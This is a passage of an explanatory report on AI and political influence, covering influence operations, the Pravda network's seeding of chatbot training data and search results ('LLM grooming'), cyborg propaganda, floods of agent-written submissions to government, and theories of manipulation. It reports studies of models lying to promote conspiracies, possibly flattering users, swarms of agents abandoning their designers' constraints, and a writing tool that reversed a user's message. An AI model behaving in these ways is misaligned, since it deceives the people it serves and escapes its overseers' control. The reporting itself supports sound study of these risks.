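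Most of this activity attracted few readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports "little or no observable engagement" with most posts in one operation that spread false claims about the company. In another case, some AI-written posts in the same batch received tens of thousands of views while others received almost none. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes such differences mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Operators who can generate many posts therefore still need accounts that people follow.

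These reports show the minimum amount of activity, but they cannot be used to estimate its average effect. Each company sees only its own users, so the reports miss operators who run freely available models on private computers. Successful deception is also harder to find than clumsy deception. These gaps are one reason Schroeder and colleagues want an independent "AI Influence Observatory" to pool evidence.

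### The Pravda network and false agreement for machines

A chatbot can also treat the repetition of a claim as evidence that people agree with it. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network as about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an estimate in a NewsGuard report held by the AI Incident Database. The sites are awkward to use and few people visit them. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that they seemed designed to influence chatbots, a practice researchers call "LLM grooming".

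The articles could reach a chatbot through its training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The articles are a tiny share of the roughly two billion items in each monthly release, but they could matter on subjects that few others write about.

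Articles in the archive do not necessarily end up in a model. DFRLab gave a large model from Meta the first sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. The same method recovered no text from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab could not properly test Pravda's own articles because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

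Chatbots that search the web can also find the sites directly. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin claims and found that only 5% of 416 answers supported the false claim, while 8% cited a Pravda site. It criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered, gaps that the researchers call "data voids".

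The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles on minor events will fill many voids, whether or not its owners intended to, and according to the audit, people can also create voids deliberately. The audit's low rates are reassuring about ordinary questions, but they are for chatbots from April 2025. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026) reported that chatbots including Google's Gemini were still citing a sanctioned pro-Russian source, in one case for a claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

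### Cyborg propaganda

A campaign can use real people instead of false personas by centrally directing an AI to write messages that they post from their own accounts. In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) call this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser issues an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. Software turns it into thousands of messages, each matched to one supporter's background and writing style, and the supporters approve and post them. The organiser then sees which messages did well and adjusts the next instruction.

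Kunst and colleagues sort coordinated influence by who owns the account and who writes the words:

| | People write the posts | Software writes the posts |
|---|---|---|
| False identities | Troll farm | Botnet |
| Real identities | Grassroots action | Cyborg propaganda |

LogiVote, a commercial example, is a platform that writes a unique comment for each user to post, according to Kunst and colleagues, who cite reporting by Rory White of Canada's National Observer. Its makers have marketed it to campaigns across the political spectrum, and it has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The reporting shows that parties can buy such a system, but nobody has measured its effect on opinion in those countries.

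LogiVote's users are real people who can vote and may sincerely hold the view they post, so they aren't bots. But their posts aren't grassroots either, because the users didn't choose the wording or the timing. Supporters have long carried printed placards and read from phone scripts. Anyone who sees fifty identical placards knows that somebody printed them, but fifty differently worded posts hide the organiser. According to Kunst and colleagues, the deception is the false impression that the users reached their view and decided to speak independently.

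The case for these tools is strong in some settings. Residents fighting a large developer may not be able to write persuasively or compete with paid advertising, and dissidents are safer when thousands of people post at once. Kunst and colleagues would accept this defence if poorly funded groups had equal access, participants could see who directs and pays for the campaign, users could substantially rewrite their messages, and the operator were publicly identifiable. They argue that the commercial systems fail all four conditions. Their evidence comes largely from promotional material and reporting on a few products, so this conclusion may not hold for the whole industry, but the conditions are still useful for judging a particular tool.

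### How a minority can tip a group

Schroeder and colleagues also project that swarms could shift social norms, based partly on laboratory games about conventions. In a 2018 experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues, people in online groups repeatedly paired off to name an object and earned money when they chose the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, a large enough minority who always used a different one could make everyone switch. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar game with language models in 2025. The models settled on shared names without central direction, and a committed minority could make them switch too.

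A swarm could easily supply a committed minority. But the games reward players only for choosing the same name as each other, and players have no reason to prefer one name over another. Much online behaviour is similar, including which slang a forum uses and perhaps which opinions its members feel safe expressing. Views on abortion or taxes are different, because people have reasons for them and lose something by giving them up. The 2018 game is therefore decent evidence that false personas could change what people say in a group, but poor evidence that they could change what people privately believe.

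The game between models is even weaker evidence about people, because no people took part, but it is more informative about swarms. Schroeder and colleagues warn that groups of agents may abandon the constraints their designers gave them and develop their own norms. An operator might then start a campaign and lose control of what its agents argue.

### Harassment and loss of trust

Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass politicians, journalists and dissidents with abuse that adapts to each target's responses. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) describes a cruder version already in use, in which thousands of fake accounts reported dissidents' accounts to the platforms. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI considered the wider effort "large-scale,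 resource-intensive and sustained". Harassment succeeds if the target stops speaking, even if it persuades no one, so the small effects on opinion in 2016 are no reason to think it would do little harm.

A general collapse of trust is more speculative. People who know that much online speech is artificial might stop believing strangers, accuse real opponents of being bots, and retreat to private groups or well-known figures. A small Canadian case shows how this could start. In August 2024, hundreds of X accounts posted that they had just attended a rally in Kirkland Lake, Ontario. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *August 3 Bot Activity on X Related to Rally in Kirkland Lake* attributed the posts to a bot network that used a poor or badly instructed language model and had only an incidental interest in Canada. Very few Canadians saw the original posts, but they led to widespread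 speculation that a political party or a foreign government was responsible.

Distrust could also protect people, because a reader who assumes that any online crowd may be fake is harder to fool with one. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that people may turn to accountable journalism, and that platforms will lose money if users leave. But distrust would hurt residents who have a real grievance and no other way to show how many they are.

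### Why independence matters even if few minds change

Sceptics can point out that the Russian posts of 2016 made up a tiny part of what voters saw, and that no one has yet documented an election decided by AI agents posing as members of the public. During Canada's 2025 election, the researcher Aengus Bridgman, quoted in CHCH's *‘It feels dystopian:’ AI-generated content about election flooded online news void*, saw a lot of AI content but no evidence that it had convinced Canadians of anything untrue. Exaggerated warnings also do harm, because they advertise the services of people who run such agents and give governments an excuse to restrict speech.

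The sceptics are probably right about average effects on national opinion, at least so far. But their evidence does not settle whether false crowds are harmful, because councillors, journalists and party officials act on what the public seems to be saying. If one operator supplies forty of the fifty objections to a tram, the council may cancel a line that most residents want, even though no resident has changed her mind. If the council suspects a false crowd and ignores all fifty objections, it also ignores ten real people. Kunst and colleagues base their case for regulation on this kind of structural risk, and do not claim that any particular campaign has changed opinion.

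Taken too far, this argument would outlaw ordinary political organising. Unions, churches and parties have always told their members what to say, and few political opinions are fully independent. A rule against hiding common direction behind apparently separate voices would still allow such organising, and applying it would not require proof that a post had changed a vote. The size of the effect still matters for deciding how much inconvenience to impose on honest users. On present evidence, identity checks for everyone who posts about politics would be a heavy burden, hard to justify by the danger to national elections alone. The case for protection is stronger in small forums and official consultations, where a few dozen false voices can look like a majority.

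## Handling comments, complaints and petitions written by AI agents

Many public bodies have a legal duty to process whatever people send them, so a council with this duty must keep reading submissions even if it suspects that many come from invented people. Some submissions will also come from residents who used AI to write objections they actually hold, and a principle against impersonation would not help the council decide how to treat them.

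### Why effort made submissions informative

Officials have long treated a complaint or an objection as a sign of need or strong opinion, partly because sending one took effort. Suppose a resident could save £200 by appealing against her council tax band, and the appeal would take an evening that she values at £40. Appealing is worthwhile only if she thinks her chance of winning is above 40 ÷ 200 = 20%. If an agent does the work for 12p, as in the Computer Weekly example, the threshold falls to 0.12 ÷ 200 = 0.06%. The valuation office, which used to hear mostly from people with a decent case, could then hear from almost everyone, and officials would learn little from the number of appeals about how many homes are in the wrong band.

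The effort of writing was a biased signal of public concern. A retired solicitor might write an appeal in an hour, while someone who struggles with official English might never manage it, so silence from a poor estate didn't prove that its residents were content. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the British civic technology charity mySociety, describes this friction as a form of rationing that affects planning objections, letters to elected representatives, freedom of information requests and consultation responses. AI agents make drafting easier, which weakens the signal but also lets in people whom the rationing kept out.

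### How strong the evidence of flooding is

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* searched for cases across 12 countries and 13 areas of government. A language model with web access proposed 2,288 services to investigate. To enter the dataset, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use, evidence of a matching change in demand, and a public statement from an official or a reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. Models gathered the evidence, and one of the researchers reviewed the cases. The study found 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions, fewer than one in twenty of the candidates.

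Officials blamed AI in 58 cases. In the other 26, only third parties such as news outlets and professional journals did. Just 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those surges began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no claim about how much of the demand AI caused or how common flooding is. But they argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but the officials were all reading the same news about AI, so their judgments may not be very independent.

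Of the cases, 76 involved longer or more complex submissions, 50 involved a larger number of them, and 42 involved both. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some of the letters ran to over 4,000 pages. An ombudswoman for social affairs in northern Germany received slightly fewer requests than her ten-year average, but the requests were more complex and AI had written more of them, according to n-tv's *Bürgerbeauftragte für Soziales erhält mehr Anfragen mit KI* (2026). An office that tracked only its totals would have missed this change. In Britain, a senior Labour Party caseworker estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that people used AI for half of the emails her team receives, according to Kommersant's (2026) summary of a Guardian report.

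Nobody has counted how many of these submissions are legitimate claims that used to be too much trouble to make. Schmitz and colleagues report that most cases involve ordinary users acting in good faith. Some involve fraud, such as AI-generated medical certificates for disability benefit in Brazil, and a few involve organised campaigns, including mass challenges to American voter rolls. Claims made in good faith can still be weak. Germans now contest benefit refusals more often, but there is no evidence that their chance of winning has risen. If that chance has held steady, 55% more claims would mean 55% more people winning money that an office had wrongly refused them.

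### Complaints to the American consumer bureau

The same uncertainty affects a dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator that forwards consumers' complaints to companies. The bureau also uses complaints to spot trends and guide its enforcement, as the Consumer Federation of America points out, so a large number of bad complaints could misdirect it. It received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the number in 2024, and 88% were about credit reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). In 2019 it received only about 150,000 complaints about credit reporting, according to Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026).

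Many of the complaints seem to have had merit. ProPublica found that more than half of one year's 2.3 million credit-reporting complaints led to relief for the consumer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replies that 95% to 98% of complaints come from credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad marks removed and use bots to file copied requests in the hope that the credit bureaus will give in. If that is right, some consumers got relief only because the bureaus gave in. But the Chamber has a stake in the dispute, and even if its figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many complaints were false, because a paid firm can file a valid complaint.

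AI probably explains only part of the growth. Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* cites an American study that put the AI-written share of complaints to the bureau at 18%. If that share applied to the 2.7 million complaints in ProPublica's count, AI wrote just under half a million of them, while the annual total had grown by about 2.4 million since 2019. Copied templates and hoaxes can also increase complaints without AI. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* describes TikTok influencers who urged people to claim a cheque from a fictitious settlement by complaining to the bureau.

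### Counting comments on American regulations

Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it normally publishes a draft and invites comments, most often through regulations.gov. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs this process, does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), written by two former federal officials who handled public comments, says that what matters under the Act is the substance of the distinct arguments. One engineer who finds an error in a formula should therefore count for more than ten thousand people who send the same slogan.

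The total still matters politically, because reporters use it to measure public interest. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate it. The comment form asked people who attached a file whether it contained comments from more than one person or entity, and if so, how many. The website added the number they entered, from 1 to 999,999, to the total for that docket, the official file on a proposed rule. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* describes how Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this on a Bureau of Land Management docket. The total went from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

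The loophole affected coverage of a White House budget office proposal to change the rules for federal grants. Reporters cited 500,000 comments. The website displayed a total of 496,606 but had publicly posted only 164,654, which Marcum and Haddad treat as roughly the true figure. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September but did not correct the old totals. A maintenance order for one Airbus model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted.

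The number of comments posted is a minimum for the number received, since agencies do not publish everything. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which probably explains most of the gap on a recent water rule, where it received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095. Agencies should publish separate counts of submissions, distinct texts and people with verified identities. None of this required AI, so a principle limited to AI-written comments would not have covered it.

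Even if officials give no weight to the number of comments, they still have to process them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of a revised limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years, changed one number and required officials to process 700,000 comments. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 23,000 hours, or some 13 years of one person's full-time work. Agencies save much of that time by grouping identical letters. If a language model words every letter differently, agencies can't group them this way, and a useful comment, such as an engineer's correction, becomes harder to find.

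### Letters in other people's names

In several documented cases, comments were filed in the names of real people who knew nothing about them. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the regulator in the Southern California gas heater case contacted 172 supposed senders and received five replies, three of them from people who knew nothing about their letters. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of supposed senders who didn't know about their letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff also found messages from one email address made to look as if different people had sent them, and a letter thanking the agency's chief executive for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

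In a similar campaign in North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents had never sent them. That campaign used CiviClick, as the Californian one did. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that reached the air regulator through a similar platform, Speak4. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that legislators have asked for an investigation.

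Both platforms advertise AI, but nobody has shown that AI wrote the disputed letters. CiviClick's chief executive denies using it in the Southern California campaign. According to GovTech, he had earlier said that the firm contacted more than half a million people. If so, a 4% response rate would be enough to produce 20,000 letters, and many could be genuine. Impersonation predates language models. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) covers firms that New York's attorney general fined over comments on internet regulation sent in the names of fake and dead people.

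AI can also misrepresent people more subtly, by rewriting their messages. Antell (2026), in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, describes a campaign website that offered to help Californians write to their attorney general about a film studio merger. She typed a message thanking him for trying to block it, and the tool turned this into a request to drop his opposition. A user who clicked through without reading the revision would have sent the opposite of her view under her own name. A consent rule should therefore require the sender to approve the final text. Checking only that she exists and visited the site would not be enough.

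### What a public body can do

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small steps. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made minor changes to the service in 13. The researchers did not measure whether these responses worked. Each of the main options excludes some people. A public body can look for signs that an option is failing.

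| Response | Whom it shuts out | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | People without documents, or with reason to hide their names | Verified senders disown their letters, or complaints dry up where problems persist |
| Caps on each sender | Charities and unions that file for many people | Similar submissions arrive under many new names |
| Fees | People with little money | Submissions fall but the share that succeed does not rise |
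| AI sorting | People with unusual points or wording | Staff who read a random batch find arguments that the software missed |
| Structured questions | People whose concern is not on the form | The box marked "other" fills up |
| Random samples of citizens | Everyone not drawn, including experts and those most affected | Few people accept, or those who do differ from the population |

Fees are quick to introduce, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests. In the council tax example, a £10 fee would raise the threshold for appealing from 0.06% to about 5%. But it would deter a poor resident with a good case before a claims company with a weak one. Many jurisdictions also forbid fees for welfare applications. Agencies can check whether a fee screens out weak claims by tracking the success rate, which should rise if it does. If the rate stays flat, the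 fee is turning away good and bad claims alike.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has chosen identity checks, and now requires people to attest that their complaint is true and to give personal details, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection agency, predicted that extra hurdles would stop few frivolous complaints and "absolutely deter legitimate ones", as reported in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*. Joann Needleman, a lawyer who works on financial regulation, countered that duplicates were burying the real disputes. Both could be right, and the bureau could find out by tracking which kinds of complaint disappear. Identity checks also make it possible to enforce caps on the number of submissions, but a limit on length is still needed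 to prevent a 4,000-page letter.

Caps can be fairer if organisations have a lawful way to exceed them. The credit bureaus' trade association wants limits on internet addresses, with a registration process for anyone with a legitimate need to file many complaints, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints*. Registration would suit a debt advice charity, but limits on addresses are cruder because everyone in a library or hostel may share one. Japanese authorities blocked internet addresses during a public consultation.

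AI could sort long comments as well as large numbers of them. Caputo argues that agencies should use AI to process comments, provided that they document each system and audit it for accuracy and fairness. In a sensible audit, staff would read a few hundred randomly chosen comments and list every distinct argument before seeing the software's summary. Structured questions reduce the need for sorting, but they make AI use harder to detect because an agent's ticked boxes look the same as a person's.

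Random samples suit questions of opinion. If 1,000 randomly chosen adults answered, the result would usually be within about three percentage points of the whole population's view, however many agents were active, because the public body picks the participants. But the sample would probably not include an engineer who had found an error in a proposal. A regulator should therefore commission a sample to measure public opinion and keep open comments to find its mistakes. It should not publish a headline count of the comments as if it were a poll.

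Schmitz and colleagues expect that making submissions harder to send will contain most floods of them, but they worry that governments will adopt this approach by default because redesigning services takes years. They recommend checking now which services are most exposed, preparing digital identity for those services, and establishing which responses are legal. mySociety would rather turn private benefits into collective ones. For example, an office that keeps receiving the same information request could publish the answer for everyone.

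### When some people have better agents

Cheap agents could either narrow or widen the gap between people who can afford professional help and people who cannot. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways access can differ: whether someone has an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Well-funded groups could use many capable agents to overwhelm a consultation, while widely available agents could fill in forms and find entitlements for people on low incomes. The argument is mostly a projection, since few people yet use agents this way.

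Caps on submissions and the American focus on substance both limit the advantage of having many agents, but not the advantage of having a good one, which a focus on substance may increase. A company whose agents can search the technical literature and draft forty distinct objections will give a regulator more to answer than residents who send one heartfelt page from a free chatbot. A cap doesn't change this if all forty objections fit in a single submission. The regulator could reduce the company's advantage by giving everyone the same free tool for questioning the draft rule and its evidence, and by asking residents for facts that only they have, such as how often a street floods.

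Blocking agents would not restore equality, because the old process favoured people with time and expertise. Beckett (2026), in *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, explains that he began building an agent to request European Commission documents after delays and refusals that few ordinary citizens would have the patience to fight. He runs a website on nicotine policy and has the skill to build an agent. An easier process would also help people without that skill, while blocking agents and changing nothing else would leave the documents available mainly to professionals.

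## Deciding which kinds of AI influence are wrong

In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as the hidden messages did. Yet the hidden messages still seem more wrong. Anyone drafting principles for AI influence therefore needs a test of wrongness based on more than the size of the effect. Philosophers and social scientists have proposed several, most of which concern effects on the listener, though some concern effects on other citizens.

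Some authors use "persuasion" to include manipulation, while others use it only for appeals to reason, as Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. Two parties could therefore sign a principle that permits persuasion and disagree about whether it permits manipulation.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by thinking about what was affecting the decision. The argument's two premises are that people govern themselves by acting for reasons they recognise as their own, and that they can allow for an influence only if they know about it. For example, a voter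 who knows that a leaflet comes from a landlords' association can discount it.

Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist's advertisement that appears only to people whom the advertiser suspects of depression, at the hours when they probably feel worst. A political equivalent would be an AI agent that brought up crime statistics whenever a user sounded frightened. Deception also counts as manipulation, because a planted false belief hides what is driving the decision. Good intentions do not remove the harm, because it lies in the process of deciding and not in the outcome. But Susser and colleagues accept that a benefit such as saving a life can outweigh this harm, so manipulation is not always wrong.

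This test can miss open pressure. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely man that it will be hurt if he votes for the other party. The chatbot hides nothing, but it is hardly giving him a reason to vote one way or the other. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert guilt-tripping. This reply is weak because guilt can work on someone who sees exactly what is happening. The test also catches some influence that few people mind. For example, Susser and colleagues find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting healthier food at eye level.

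In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock argue that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would have to show by experiment that a technique reduces autonomy. If they are right, a drafter cannot assume that hidden influence by definition takes away a voter's freedom.

### Influence that gets round reasoning

On a rival account, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's ability to deliberate. Subliminal messaging is the classic example. This account rests on the premise that respecting people means giving them something they can evaluate. It also explains why it is wrong for a companion chatbot to guilt-trip a user into supporting a tax policy, since the chatbot's supposed feelings are no reason to prefer one policy to another.

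A rule against only those kinds of influence that impair people's reasoning would miss some lies. Suppose an agent invents a study showing that rent control doubled homelessness in some city. A careful reader can weigh the study against other evidence and reason sensibly to a conclusion, but the agent's operator has still wronged her. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, avoids this problem by including deception in his definition of manipulation, but then a ban on lying would already rule out much of what the definition covers.

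A principle against emotional appeals would rule out a lot of honest speech. For example, an anti-smoking film might show children mourning their father, which provokes a reaction before viewers start to reason. But the film is also accurate, and it helps them understand what a statistic about early death means.

It is also unclear how the test applies to a large volume of claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues pitted an AI against expert debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Each was a reason that a listener could in principle assess, but nobody can check 37 during a short chat. Overwhelming someone's judgment is different from bypassing it, but it may leave the person no better off than bypassing it would.

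### Missing information and unfree choices

In *Organized persuasive communication*, Bakir, Herring and colleagues (2019) start from consent, which they define as informed and freely given agreement. Deception makes agreement uninformed, and threats and inducements mean it isn't freely given. Deception includes lying, distortion, omission and misdirection (using true information to draw attention away from a problem).

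This test works well for identifying campaigns that mislead without lying. A fossil fuel company could fund a campaign that misleads people by quoting only the few scientists who doubt that humans are changing the climate, even if every quotation is genuine. Hiding a campaign's source counts as deception by omission. The British Foreign Office once supplied reports to media outlets through the London Radio Service, and many outlets either did not know that the government was behind it or did not make this clear to their audiences. An AI agent that poses as a worried resident similarly hides who is behind its messages.

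Applied strictly, the test is too demanding for advocates. Bakir and colleagues say that a campaign must not leave out information that would have changed the listener's mind. A candidate who followed this rule would have to present her opponent's best argument whenever it might persuade the listener. They also class promises of tax cuts as manipulative, because the benefit leads people to vote for someone they would otherwise reject. But a tax cut is a policy, and voters need to know what a government would do for them. A drafter can keep the information requirement and ban only private inducements, such as paying people for their votes.

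### Relationships and cognitive autonomy

Cognitive autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs and make choices that they would stand by after careful thought in favourable circumstances. Someone could gradually lose some of it through months of conversation, even if no message was false. This concern is mainly about AI companions, and it rests on the argument that people can be manipulated more effectively through a relationship than through individual messages.

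Advertisers and campaigns have mostly sent people one-way messages, and even carefully targeted ones have changed behaviour less than critics feared. People take more notice of those they trust and admire. They are more likely to believe that a candidate is corrupt if they hear it from a friend than from a stranger, and wanting the friend's approval gives them another reason to agree. Until now, anyone who wanted to exploit this had to spend months winning one person's trust, and might still fail. A companion chatbot can build that kind of relationship at almost no cost with as many people as will talk to it.

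A campaigner could befriend a voter and then leave an AI to keep up the friendship, returning only at decisive moments. An AI could pose as a human friend from the start. Or someone could knowingly befriend an AI companion, and a new owner could later buy the company that runs it and use it to promote a cause. Telling users they are talking to software would not protect them in this last case, because they already know.

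The argument is plausible but largely untested, because the large persuasion experiments did not involve AI companions. A realistic experiment would have to manipulate people through a friendship, which few ethics committees should approve.

Ordinary friendship is the main difficulty for this test. A teenager who copies an admired older sister's politics may hold views that she would drop if she thought about them properly, yet the sister has done nothing wrong. The purchased companion is different because an outsider is using the relationship for a purpose the user doesn't know about. Cognitive autonomy explains why that hidden purpose matters so much, but it doesn't by itself distinguish the two cases.

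### Unequal influence and domination

Influence can also be unfair to people who never took part in the conversation. Suppose a billionaire pays for AI agents to have an honest discussion of inheritance tax with every voter in the country, while the other side can afford only a few thousand conversations. The agents deceive no one, but citizens on the other side can complain that most voters never heard their case. This complaint assumes that citizens should have a roughly equal opportunity to influence political decisions, whatever their wealth.

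Equality of influence cannot be the only test, because a brilliant speaker also has far more influence than her neighbours, and it would be absurd to silence her when her audience chose to listen. The test is most convincing when it targets reach that was bought, as the billionaire's was. A drafter would still have to decide how much inequality is too much.

Domination means being subject to power that someone else can use at will. On this view, the power is objectionable even while its owner behaves well. If half the electorate asked one company's assistant their political questions, the company could change the answers by adding a paragraph of instructions, as Velez and colleagues did. Voters would have grounds to object to that power even if the company never used it.

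Public broadcasters and encyclopedias are hard cases for this test, since their editors could also slant what millions of people read. Most people tolerate that power because the editors follow published rules and readers can go elsewhere. So the objection is more to the lack of checks on such power than to its size. The test also doesn't cover a lone swindler who lies to one pensioner, so it needs to be paired with a test for deception.

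### The free-speech objection

Defenders of free speech would argue first that listeners have an interest in hearing good arguments. A voter deciding about rent control wants the best case on each side, and an argument is no worse because software produced it. If a chatbot tells her that a proposal would discourage building, she can consider the claim and look for evidence. A law that prevented the chatbot from telling her would leave her less informed and treat her as someone who needs protection from arguments. It would also require an official to decide which influence is legitimate, and officials have a stake in what voters believe. People who cannot hire a speechwriter would lose a source of well-written arguments, while those who can would still have one.

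Human persuaders also deceive and manipulate, so comparing AI with them is a weak basis for condemning it. Bakir and colleagues list President Nixon's lies about Watergate, American officials' lies about arms sales to Iran, and a British government dossier that exaggerated the evidence of Iraqi weapons. Ordinary campaigning also includes flattery, appeals to fear and selective quotation. A principle that held AI to a standard politicians ignore could prevent it from correcting a politician's lies.

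This is a strong case against banning AI from political argument, but a weaker one for letting AI deceive, because it relies on listeners to tell good arguments from bad. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When the researchers allowed the models to lie, truth had no consistent advantage, and participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative.

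The remedies were mild: telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and corrections afterwards reversed the effect. An accuracy requirement therefore serves the interest behind the free-speech objection, and voters can still hear the model's arguments.

Critics of AI persuasion also appeal to scale, since one operator can repeat a lie in a million conversations, far more than a dishonest canvasser could hold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, replies that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it. This lack of evidence is a good reason to avoid emergency measures, though successful covert campaigns may have gone unnoticed. Scale multiplies the harm of a dishonest argument and lets people with money buy more of the public's attention,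 but it does not make an honest argument wrong, any more than printing did.

Secrecy is a good reason to object to AI influence, because listeners have an interest in knowing who is speaking. A claim about the cost of electric heaters deserves more suspicion if a gas company is paying for it. Anonymous speech also has value, especially for dissidents, but an AI agent can disclose that it is software without naming the person behind it.

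The free-speech argument also assumes that many speakers compete. If a few companies' models supply most voters with their political arguments, those companies can restrict what listeners hear even if no law does. Giving a government the same control would be no better. In *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy*, Vică, Voinea and colleagues (2026) propose a "Principle of Accountable Free Expression" with three criteria: someone takes responsibility for the speech, economic power does not dominate it, and people can verify where it came from. They developed the principle for virtual reality, but all three criteria could apply to a text conversation, and none requires an official to judge the opinion expressed.

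### Deliberation as a standard

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to assess AI's influence by measurement, using the deliberative poll as their standard. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this kind of poll in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. The organisers then survey the participants again. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind.

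The researchers took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They did not tell the models to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model as a "discussion partner", and the rest talked to it about travel.

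People who discussed the political issues moved an average of 0.94 points in either direction on a 0–10 scale. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. A match this close would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.02 for the political issues and 0.01 for the questions about chatbots), and the travel group showed no such match. The six models had similar effects, although users liked some much more than others. Choosing a rival company's model may therefore change a user's experience more than it changes the political influence.

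But the AI conversations did not bring people closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but barely changed (+0.03) in the AI conversations. The overall spread of opinions shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the AI conversations, though the growth was not clearly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear, while a stranger from the other party would not, but their data cannot confirm this.

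Deliberation is a fairer standard than any list of correct opinions, since its supporters need not agree on the answers in advance. But someone still chooses the experts and writes the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method comes from Western liberal traditions. They also acknowledge that polls go out of date, and they left out immigration for that reason. Reducing disagreement is not always an improvement, because a minority whose rights are at stake may be correct to refuse a compromise that most participants find reasonable.

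The benchmark's larger weakness is that it compares results and not methods. A chatbot could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by lying to them, or in the other direction by telling them something true that the briefing left out. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls. The benchmark is better suited to finding cases to question, especially where a model moves opinion away from the deliberative result and towards its maker's commercial interest. It is little help in judging a campaign chatbot that argues for one policy, because the comparison depends on a pattern across many proposals.

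### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

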